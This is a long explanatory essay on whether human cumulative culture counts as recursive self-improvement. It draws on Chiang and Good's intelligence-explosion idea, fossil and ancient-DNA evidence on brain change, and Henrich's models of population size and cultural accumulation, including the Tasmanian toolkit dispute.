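# Whether accumulated culture counts as recursive self-improvement of human intelligence

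## The question and the terms it needs

Cumulative culture consists of the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and add to over generations, until no individual could have invented them alone. Farming, writing, arithmetic and medicine are examples. Its effects show in the difference between a child born ten thousand years ago and one born today, who have similar brains. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for machine learning, wrote in an essay that the earlier child, even with unusual gifts, would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. The child born today reads at six or seven, learns long division a few years later, and as an adult may help to design aircraft. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that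 studies risks from advanced AI, quotes Chollet's essay at length.

Something improved a great deal between those two births, but it is not obvious whether it was human intelligence. One view is that human intelligence improved itself, because people used what they knew to learn more, and used that to learn more again. Another is that minds stayed the same while tools and knowledge accumulated. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much brains have changed, and partly about what "intelligence", "self" and "recursive" mean.

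### Chiang's claim and Good's explosion

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a March 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*, that human civilisation repeatedly makes itself more capable. He did not think the same was true of AI programs, and was responding to the worry that they might design better and better versions of themselves without end. Olsen summarised that worry for the University of Notre Dame in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

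Chiang thought people born ten thousand years ago were as clever as people born now and could learn just as well. Later people have more technology, including cognitive tools, which are learned or external aids to thinking such as positional numerals, writing and calculus. A better plough gives a farmer more grain, but cognitive tools make the next invention easier, and that invention may be another cognitive tool. Writing lets an inventor keep a record of failed designs and send it to someone in another city, and calculus lets an engineer work out how a design will behave before anybody builds it. Chiang therefore places the self-improvement "at the level of human civilization as a whole", a phrase quoted in a reply to him, *Until Its Time Comes*. *Until Its Time Comes* mostly agrees with him on this point but rejects his conclusion about computers, so one can accept the claim about civilisation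 without accepting the claim about machines.

The worry that Chiang was answering goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine would be better at it than people are and could design a machine better than itself. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", his term for the runaway improvement that would follow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, credits this passage with bringing the idea into philosophy. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* continues the quotation to Good's remark that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make",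 provided it was docile enough to let people control it. Once people had built the first ultraintelligent machine, Good expected such machines to design all the later ones, whereas in Chiang's loop people keep inventing throughout.

Later writers named the mechanism behind the explosion recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with giving the term its meaning in the 2000s. It refers to self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task. Memorising an opening helps a chess player win more games. Finding a better way to study makes her next improvement come sooner, and she can use that method to learn how to study better still.

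As a first definition, recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's gains increase its ability to make further gains to itself. The process need not be explosive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a chain in which one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and he applies the term even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. The system also need not be a single mind working on its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) extends the definition to a research system made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A civilisation is therefore at least a candidate, even though it has no single mind or source code.

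### Three senses of "intelligence"

Whether people today are more intelligent than their distant ancestors depends on which of three things "intelligent" refers to. Native capacity is a person's inborn potential to learn and reason. Developed ability is what a person's mind can do unaided after upbringing, schooling and practice. Equipped capability is what a person or group can achieve with tools, records and collaborators.

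No newborn can multiply 47 by 68, but almost any newborn has the potential to learn how, and that potential is part of native capacity. If brains have changed as little as Chiang supposed, a baby from ten thousand years ago raised in a modern family would learn multiplication at school like everyone else.

By the age of twelve, a schoolgirl may be able to multiply 47 by 68 in her head by adding forty 68s (2,720) and seven 68s (476) to get 3,196. This skill is an example of developed ability. A boy of the same age ten thousand years ago could not have done it because nobody had taught him a method, though there was nothing wrong with his brain.

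The girl can multiply ten-digit numbers slowly with a pencil or immediately with a phone. If she later works in an engineering office, she, her colleagues and their software can do the millions of multiplications needed to check whether a bridge will stand. These are all examples of equipped capability, though the last belongs more to the office than to her.

Developed ability is hard to classify because it belongs to a person's own mind but comes from culture. The girl can split 47 into 40 and 7 in her head, but the trick relies on decimal numerals, which other people devised and she learned at school, so it is as much a product of culture as the phone. Someone who believes that culture has made individuals more intelligent will point to developed ability, while someone who denies it will point to native capacity, even if they agree on every fact about the girl. Developed ability can also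 fall while equipped capability rises, as when an adult who always has a phone forgets long multiplication.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on machine superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a system's design from its actual capabilities given the available data. The design, which for humans is the genetic code, affects how intelligent the system could become with the best possible data. They say culture did more than genes to make humans "more intelligent (cognitively capable)" in the recent past, giving textbooks, encyclopedias and scientific and technological artefacts as examples. This claim is about equipped capability, with some developed ability mixed in. A reader who took it to be about native capacity would think it plainly false.

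### The argument in steps

With these terms Chiang's claim becomes an argument that a critic can attack at particular points.

1. Native capacity has changed little in ten thousand years.
2. Equipped capability has grown enormously over the same period.
3. The growth came from accumulated knowledge, larger populations and specialisation.
4. Accumulated knowledge helps people to produce more knowledge.
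5. A system whose gains raise its power to make further gains is recursively self-improving.

Therefore human civilisation is a recursively self-improving system.

The conclusion needs only premises 4 and 5 and the assumption that knowledge benefits the civilisation that has it. The first three premises are meant to establish what has been improving. If native capacity had risen steeply, natural selection might explain much of the growth in what people can do, leaving less for culture to explain.

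Premise 3 treats several causes as one, though they can operate separately. Genewein and colleagues distinguish knowledge from the division of labour. They argue that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive, even with every earlier scientific text at his disposal. The texts gave him accumulated knowledge, but he had time to use it because other people farmed. Population size is a third cause, since more people can work on more problems at once. A critic might accept that knowledge helps people produce more knowledge and still hold that most of the growth came from having more people.

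Premise 4 is a truism if "helps" means only that old knowledge goes into making new knowledge, which is true of every scientist with a library. Writing, printing and digital networks preserve knowledge and let people share it, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, so each contributor has less to do over again. On a stronger reading, "helps" means that the next advance of the same size now takes less work. *From Grind to Grasp* requires this stronger kind of help. It defines a recursive gain as one where a system helps build the next system, which then needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Such gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they continue along a whole sequence of systems.

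A civilisation could pass the weak test and fail the strong one even while its progress sped up. Suppose that each discovery takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before, but the number of researchers triples from one discovery to the next. The time between discoveries will then keep shrinking. Premise 5 refers to a system's "power to make further gains" without specifying whether that power is the whole civilisation's output or its output per unit of effort.

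Another difficulty with premise 5 is that it may be too broad. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which fits "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". Steel, for example, goes into the machines that make better steel. If that is enough, the steel industry qualifies as well as civilisation, and the conclusion is hardly worth arguing for.

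At the other extreme, Cunningham and colleagues cite a definition that requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement. This rules out steel, because people improve steel from outside. It less clearly rules out civilisation, because the people who improve a civilisation are members of it. Whether that makes the improvement *self*-improvement in any interesting sense depends on how much of the system has to change, and which part.

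### Who accepts the conclusion, and why forecasters care

Others share Chiang's view. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, hold that every earlier "intelligence explosion" was the emergence of a new social unit of thought rather than an upgrade to individual brains. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy as a whole; the system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was". Genewein and colleagues count both cultural evolution and the division of labour as forms of recursive improvement, though they add that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, with no further philosophical meaning.

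Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion because, he argues, culture has not changed the human brain, which does the improving. He and Chiang therefore both rely on premise 1. Chiang infers from it that the improvement must have taken place in culture, while Yudkowsky infers that the improvement never reached the part that matters. Better evidence about ancient brains could undermine both arguments, but it would not by itself decide between them.

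Cunningham and colleagues set the label aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration. For AI, this means that progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power for training. This question is clearer, but it is harder to apply to a civilisation because population is not simply an outside input. Better farming, for example, helps populations grow.

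The label affects which past cases long-run forecasters treat as comparable. If civilisation is a recursively self-improving system, it is one example with thousands of years of history, and its pace is some guide to the pace of others. Chollet used the human case this way to argue that self-improving machines would bring no sudden break. Otherwise, civilisation's history is a much weaker guide, and forecasters have to rely more on theory or on the short record of AI.

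The label also makes it easy to assume that any process with this structure must be fast. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some necessary input becomes a bottleneck. The range of possible speeds is very wide. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year needs almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad presents in order to criticise, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. A system on either path could satisfy premise 5.

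## How much human brains have changed

Premise 1 of Chiang's argument is that native capacity has changed little in ten thousand years. Researchers can't test the learning ability of people who died that long ago, so they rely on skulls, which preserve the size and outer shape of the brain, and on DNA from old bones. Skulls show no sign that brains have grown in that time. The DNA is harder to interpret, because some genetic variants that are now associated with higher test scores did become more common.

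### Brain size and shape in fossils

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Their braincases held about 1,400 millilitres, which is within the range of people alive today, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*. Our species has therefore had brains of modern size for thirty times as long as premise 1 requires.

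Those early brains had a different shape from ours. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) compared 20 ancient skulls with 89 from present-day people, using CT scans to make endocasts, which are virtual casts of the inside of the braincase. The endocasts from Jebel Irhoud are long and low, like those of Neanderthals, whereas those of people today are rounder. Most of the rounding came from outward bulging of the parietal lobes, which contribute to planning, handling numbers and using tools, and of the cerebellum, which coordinates movement and also plays a part in language and working memory. Only fossils younger than 35,000 years had the fully modern shape, so the paper dates the end of the change to between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

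That range is wide because the sample has a long gap. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) lists four skulls from 120,000 to 115,000 years ago and then none until 36,000 years ago, so the modern shape could have appeared at almost any point in between.

It is also unclear what effect the rounding had on thinking, because an endocast records a brain's surface but not its wiring. Neubauer accepts in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* that a change in shape does not necessarily mean a change in mental function. Some of his colleagues suspect that a large brain above a small face has to be round, but he replies that both features appeared long before the rounding began. He also points out that babies are born with fairly elongated brains, which become round within a few months, while much of the brain's wiring is forming. A new adult shape therefore suggests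 a change in early wiring. This is a reasonable clue, but it is far from a measurement of ability. The date of the rounding matters more for premise 1, and even the latest possible date is 25,000 years too early to count against it.

### Whether brains have shrunk

Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk since the last ice age. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled 985 measurements of skull capacity from humans and their extinct relatives over ten million years to estimate when the trend in brain size changed direction or speed. They found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, slowed somewhat about 1.5 million years ago, and gave way to a steep decline about 3,000 years ago. The estimated rate of decline is about 50 times the earlier rate of growth and amounts to a loss of about 11 per cent over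 3,000 years, with a wide margin of error.

They suggested that culture caused human brains to shrink. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and once people could store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups, an individual may have benefited less from a large brain. If so, rising equipped capability allowed brains to shrink.

*Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (Villmoare and Grabowski, 2022) reanalysed the same data and found no decline in brain size. More than half of the specimens were from the most recent hundred years, and only 23 skulls were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. Those 23 came from places as far apart as Algeria, England, China and Kenya, where farming and complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski kept only the *Homo sapiens* skulls, averaged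 their brain sizes by century, and found no turning point in either the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000. They concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable".

In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues objected to the averaging because it gives one unusual skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed a disputed collection that had supplied many of the recent skulls, added some from the missing period, and compared averages directly. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls older than 11,700 years averaged 1,458 millilitres, compared with about 1,304 for recent people. Using several modern datasets, they estimated the decline at 100 to 150 millilitres. They also cited almost ninety years of earlier work, including a survey of 14,000 skulls that found a decline of the same size.

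The reply's evidence that brains shrank is stronger than its evidence for when they shrank. Comparing old skulls with recent ones is enough to show a decline, but dating it requires skulls from the middle of the period. The size of the drop also depends on which skulls go into the modern average. An older worldwide collection of 5,288 skulls averages 1,349 millilitres, which would make the drop about 109 millilitres instead of 154. By one estimate in the 2021 paper, smaller bodies account for only about 22 millilitres of the decline.

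Neither side thinks brains have grown, which is what matters for premise 1. A smaller average brain also need not mean a weaker average mind. DeSilva and his co-authors put Albert Einstein's brain at about 1,291 millilitres, slightly below their modern average.

### What ancient DNA shows

A brain could improve without getting bigger, and genes offer a more direct test of this. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. It tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had become steadily more or less common over time, beyond what migration, mixing and chance would explain. It found strong evidence of natural selection at 479 places in the genome.

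Mental traits depend on a great many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so geneticists combine them into a polygenic score. They first study living people to estimate how a trait, such as time spent in school, differs on average with each extra copy of a variant. They then add up the estimates for all the copies a person carries. If each copy of one variant is associated with two extra days of school and each copy of another with one day less, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores plus three days. Real scores use vastly more variants, and geneticists can calculate them for skeletons as well as for living people.

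Akbari and colleagues calculated the change in average scores, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely people's scores vary). The table gives some of their results, each with a standard error of 0.10 to 0.13.

| What the variants predict today | Change in average score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
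| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

Based on the trend for intelligence tests alone, someone with the average polygenic score of ten thousand years ago would be at about the 23rd percentile of polygenic scores today. This does not mean that they would be at the 23rd percentile for intelligence.

The trend in the schooling score could reflect migration rather than selection. If newcomers who carry different variants replace the people of a region, its average score changes without any selection. Before correction for ancestry, the score for height appeared to have changed with overwhelming statistical significance, but the change disappeared after the correction. The trend for schooling remained. It also appeared when Akbari and colleagues used estimates of each variant's effect from East Asian populations, whose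 ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient Europe. Estimates from studies of families supported it more weakly. Selection probably did make the variants more common.

It is much less clear what selection was favouring. There were no schools for most of the period, and the estimates all come from industrial societies. A variant that helps a child sit through lessons today may have spread among early farmers for some unrelated reason. The variants that raise the schooling score overlap heavily with those that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection on metabolism could have raised the schooling score as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, such as motivation, but could not tell which part selection had favoured. They also found no trend in variants that predict brain volume, so their results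 don't support the idea that selection was shrinking brains in this region.

Some genetic variants also predict schooling without affecting the carrier's mind. Parents share genes with their children and also choose their books, neighbourhood and bedtime. A variant that influences how people raise children will therefore be correlated with longer schooling in the next generation, even if it doesn't affect a child's own ability to learn.

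Even taken at face value, a polygenic score is a weak predictor. Suppose, for illustration, that the score for intelligence tests has a correlation of 0.3 with test results. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then predicts a rise of about 0.22 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.74) in results, or roughly three IQ points. The true genetic change could be larger, since scores miss many variants whose effects are too small to detect. It could also be zero, if the variants matter only in societies with classrooms and exams.

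The timing limits how much of history this selection could explain. Nearly all of the trend in the scores for schooling and intelligence tests comes from before about 2,000 years ago. The trend has been close to flat since then, a period that includes the arrival of printing, modern science and industry. In Iceland it has reversed. Akbari and colleagues note that selection there lowered the schooling score over the last century, as Kong and colleagues reported in 2017. Icelanders did not become less educated, because schooling expanded far faster than any gene could spread or disappear.

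All these figures are for West Eurasia. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) point out that such research has largely been limited to Europe. They analysed DNA from 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and found 31 strong signals of selection. Their sample is less than half the size of Akbari and colleagues' and is spread over five regions, which makes weak trends across thousands of variants much harder to detect. It is still not known whether the scores for schooling and intelligence tests moved in the same way outside West Eurasia.

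### How culture may have enlarged the brain

Over a longer period, premise 1 is plainly false. Brains in the human lineage more than tripled in size over the last few million years, and culture may be part of the reason. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, propose that brains grew because they could store and manage useful knowledge, whether their owners worked it out alone or learned it from others. In the human case, they argue, this led to a feedback loop:

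1. A somewhat larger brain lets an animal learn more by trial and error, so its group comes to hold more useful knowledge.
2. Once there is enough knowledge to copy, copying pays better than rediscovery. Selection favours good learners, especially those who seek out the most knowledgeable adults instead of copying only their parents.
3. Good learners also pick up other people's lucky improvements, so knowledge builds up over the generations.
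4. The added knowledge brings in more food and helps more of the young survive. Groups grow, and individuals can afford larger brains.
5. Larger brains in larger groups hold still more knowledge, and the cycle starts again. Childhood lengthens, because there is more to learn.

The model rests on a trade-off between the cost of a brain and the value of what is in it. In the simulation, an individual with brain size *b* and knowledge *a* dies before reproducing with probability

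(*b*² / 10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

where λ stands for how much knowledge helps survival in a given environment, and *a* can never exceed *b*. With a brain of size 50 and no knowledge, the risk of death is 25 per cent. If the same brain is full and λ is 1, the risk falls to about 9 per cent, and if λ is 2 it falls to about 3 per cent. An empty brain of size 100 is always fatal. Large brains can therefore evolve only where there is something to fill them with, and for a species that lives by copying, this means knowledge that others already have.

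Muthukrishna and colleagues started the simulation with 50 groups of ten individuals, who knew nothing and could learn only by themselves. They ran it for 200,000 generations, which for humans would be five to six million years, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The model produces a human-like take-off only under narrow conditions. Learners have to copy accurately, for example, and a take-off is less likely where a few individuals have most of the offspring. Under the hypothesis, knowledge can also keep growing after brains stop, as they must when babies' heads become too large for safe birth. People can then divide knowledge among specialists or spend longer teaching it. This fits the fossils well, since brains had reached modern size by 300,000 years ago and most cumulative culture came later.

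A simulation can show that a process would work, but not that it happened. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites studies of primates and of whales and dolphins in which species with larger brains tend to rely more on learning from one another. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but one would expect roughly the same pattern if brains had grown to keep track of friends and rivals in large groups, with better learning as a by-product.

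*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Hubbe and Harvati measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and tested which of six patterns of evolution best fitted the changes. If knowledge had steadily favoured larger brains, a model of gradual selection in one direction should have fitted well. For the main change in braincase shape on the line to *Homo sapiens*, that model received under 4 per cent of the statistical support, against 96 per cent for random drift. For overall size it received almost none, and a model in which size fluctuates around a fixed average fitted best.

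This result weakens the case for steady selection without ruling it out. The line to *Homo sapiens* had only six steps, and the earliest consisted of two skulls. The method also penalises complicated models, so it tends to favour simple ones when data are few. Hubbe and Harvati say they may lack the data to test for selection in bursts, and a feedback loop that took off under special conditions might well look like such bursts.

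Their own explanation still gives culture a role. They suggest that hunting and cooking supplied more energy, which loosened the limits on brain size. The expensive-tissue hypothesis, which *Through Time and Across Traits* summarises, similarly proposes that a richer diet allowed a smaller gut, and that the energy saved could support a larger brain. On these accounts culture made it possible to support large brains, whereas Muthukrishna and colleagues think it also made them advantageous. Either way, cultural learning probably helped to change the human brain.

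Biologists call this two-way influence gene–culture coevolution, and it continued after farming began. Akbari and colleagues think light skin spread partly because farmers in dim northern climates ate little vitamin D and needed to make more of it from sunlight. They also found that selection on immunity intensified in the Bronze Age, perhaps because people lived closer to each other and to their animals. The clearest effects of culture on human genes in the last ten thousand years are in skin, metabolism and resistance to disease.

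### The version of premise 1 that survives

To be defensible, Premise 1 should say only that native capacity has changed too little over the last ten thousand years to explain more than a small part of the growth in what people can do. This allows for some change in either direction, since brains may have shrunk by as much as a tenth and selection may have raised some abilities slightly.

The evidence that human brains stayed much the same is strongest for the last 2,000 years, when the relevant genetic trends in West Eurasia were nearly flat and equipped capability grew fastest. It is weaker for the 8,000 years before that, because nobody knows what the shift in polygenic scores meant for ability at the time, or whether it also happened outside West Eurasia. It is not safe to assume that brains were stable before about 35,000 years ago, when they may still have been changing shape. Over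 a million years or more, the assumption is false, and Yudkowsky's claim that culture left the brain unchanged is probably false too.

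## How populations accumulate knowledge that no member could invent

If native capacity changed too little to explain most of what people have gained in the past ten thousand years, most of the gain must have come from what they learned from one another. Hunter-gatherers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. They used seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and a small mistake in straightening the shaft or attaching the feathers could spoil the arrow. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses making these arrows as an example of a skill that people can't easily work out for themselves.

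### Copying, change and the ratchet

Procedures like this can build up when people copy one another closely but with slight differences, and when learners prefer to copy whoever does the job best. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning back. Each improvement turns the wheel forwards, and faithful copying acts as the catch because it keeps the improvement in use after its inventor has died.

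Copying introduces variation even when people try to copy exactly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which each person in a chain resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous person's. People can't see size differences of less than about 3 per cent, so they made small errors, and the handaxes in separate chains became increasingly different in size. Errors were larger when people modelled figurines in clay, at about 8 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for beginners. Such errors are as likely to make a tool worse as better, so they add variety but raise average quality only if learners choose the better versions to copy.

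Copying a difficult technique may also require watching someone do it. In *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task* (2014), groups built weight-bearing devices from reed and clay, and the results supported the view that such skills accumulate only if learners can imitate the maker's actions. An earlier experiment had found no advantage for imitation. The results may differ because people can work out how to make only some objects by looking at the finished product.

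Humans seem to be unusually good at this kind of learning. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden food or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social problems the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that. The widest gap was in learning a solution by watching someone else.

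Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the conditions favoured the children, who interacted with their own species and had a parent nearby. The children also had more than two years of human upbringing, so the tests compared developed ability rather than native capacity. The results still fit the idea that a human child starts with at most a modest lead in general problem-solving and a large one in learning from others.

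### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) describe a population of such learners as a collective brain, a system that produces, stores and recombines ideas through social learning. They compare its members to neurons, and argue that an innovation doesn't depend on any particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron. People also don't need to know why a technology works in order to use it.

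Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that new ideas come from luck, from combining old ideas, and from small improvements. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove. To see the value of the accident, he also needed to know what problems rubber products had, which he had learned from a rubber company. Muthukrishna and Henrich concede that they rely on well-known cases like this one because nobody has systematically counted how often luck or recombination contributes to an invention.

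Three things determine how fast a collective brain innovates:

- **Sociality** is the number of people whom a learner can observe and copy. It depends on how well connected a population is as well as on its size.
- **Transmission fidelity** is how accurately learners copy. Patient teachers, a long childhood and writing all improve it.
- **Transmission variance** is how much learners' versions differ. Most departures from the original are mistakes, but a population that copies selectively can keep the few that help.

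The three can work against one another. People in constant contact tend to become more alike, which reduces variance. Variance is also the hardest of the three to test in real societies. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a comparison of 68 countries in which those with a wider spread of values and beliefs were more innovative, but the correlation could have many other causes, such as wealth.

### How many learners a skill needs

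Henrich's 2004 model puts the same three factors into a formula. It describes a group of N learners who differ in some skill, such as making nets. In each generation they all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

Two quantities describe the copying. The copying loss, α, is the gap between the skill of the person copied and the level that learners most commonly reach. The spread, β, measures how much the learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that these results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The average skill then changes in each generation by

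Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the curve. The formula follows in four steps:

1. Let m be the most common level of skill in the present generation. The long upper tail pulls the average slightly higher, to m + 0.577β.
2. The best of N people has an expected skill of m + β(0.577 + ln N), which is β ln N above the average.
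3. Learners who copy her most often end up α below her. The tail again pulls their average up, so on average they are α − 0.577β below her.
4. The new average therefore exceeds the old one by β ln N − (α − 0.577β), which is the same as the formula.

Skill grows only if the best person's lead over the average is larger than the average loss in copying. This requires the number of learners, N, to exceed e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7, the threshold is about 616 learners. The table gives the threshold for skills that are easier or harder to copy.

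| α/β | Chance that a learner surpasses the person copied | Learners needed for the skill to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 226 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

Suppose α is 7 points and β is 1 point. Among 1,000 learners, the best is on average 6.9 points above the mean, and those who copy her lose 6.4 points, so the group gains half a point. Among 400 learners, the best is only 6.0 points above the mean while the loss is still 6.4, so the group gets worse. Someone in the smaller group may still occasionally have a brilliant idea, but the next generation will probably lose it.

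Each additional person helps less than the one before. Multiplying the population by ten adds 2.3β to the change per generation, whether the population grows from 100 to 1,000 or from a million to ten million.

The best person's large lead depends on the Gumbel distribution's long upper tail. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of 1,000 people is on average 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 in an ordinary bell curve. On an IQ-style scale, these are scores of 181 and 149. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) objects that the model works as Henrich claims only if skill levels are implausibly high. Muthukrishna and Henrich answer this kind of objection by pointing out that other researchers have obtained the same relationship with other distributions. The best member of a larger group tends to be better under any ordinary distribution, but how much better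 depends on the tail. The figure of 616 is therefore an illustration, and would become an estimate only if someone measured α and β for a real skill.

Another objection is that the effect of population size depends on whom people copy. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point to fieldwork suggesting that children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent, or only the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill.

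In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answered that the 2004 paper had already covered the first case. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. With p at 0.1, skill changes at a tenth of the speed, but the threshold stays at 616. Population size stops mattering only if p is exactly zero. They also cite evidence that people commonly learn first from their parents and then switch to someone more successful, as Aka foragers in central Africa do when they learn from great hunters. This answers the point about parents well, but it does less to answer another of Vaesen and colleagues' criticisms, that a shrinking group could protect a valued skill by spending more time practising it.

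### The Tasmanian dispute

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets.

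Some of the difference seems to reflect losses. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared, about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist has suggested that they came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Meanwhile, stone tools became finer.

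Henrich started from an estimated Tasmanian population of 4,000 and excluded children, the old, and whichever sex didn't practise a given skill, which left 800 to 1,000 learners. Tasmanians had belonged to a much larger pool of learners before the seas rose. For a skill with α/β of 8, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 turns a gain of 0.87β per generation into a loss of 0.52β. For a skill with α/β of 5, the same fall only slows the improvement. The model can therefore explain why some crafts declined while others advanced, without assuming that Tasmanians were less able than other people.

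Comparisons with other societies, though only a few, count against the idea that Tasmanians gave up tools only because the tools were no longer worth making in their climate. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in similar or colder conditions and also hunted seals, yet had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with the South American mainland. The Tiwi, who lived on tropical islands north of Australia and had little contact with outsiders, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging peoples.

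Vaesen and colleagues dispute the losses themselves. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After abandoning bone points, Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women towed by swimming alongside.

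If bone points were easier to copy than baskets, the model predicts that baskets should have disappeared first. Henrich suggests that some of the lost bone tools were used to sew warm clothes, in which case the loss would include sewing as well as toolmaking. But nobody has measured how hard any of these skills is to copy, so supporters and opponents of the model can call whatever vanished complex or simple to suit their argument. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred Tasmania to a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on it. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it leaves Tasmania as a possible example of an effect of population size, not as evidence for one.

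### Toolkits in other societies

Comparisons between many societies provide a broader test. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten island societies in Oceania. Malekula had 13 for about 1,100 people, Tonga had 55 for 17,500, and Hawaii had 71 for 275,000. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but fewer than six times as many kinds of tool, a diminishing return consistent with tool variety growing with the logarithm of population. Exceptions included the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool.

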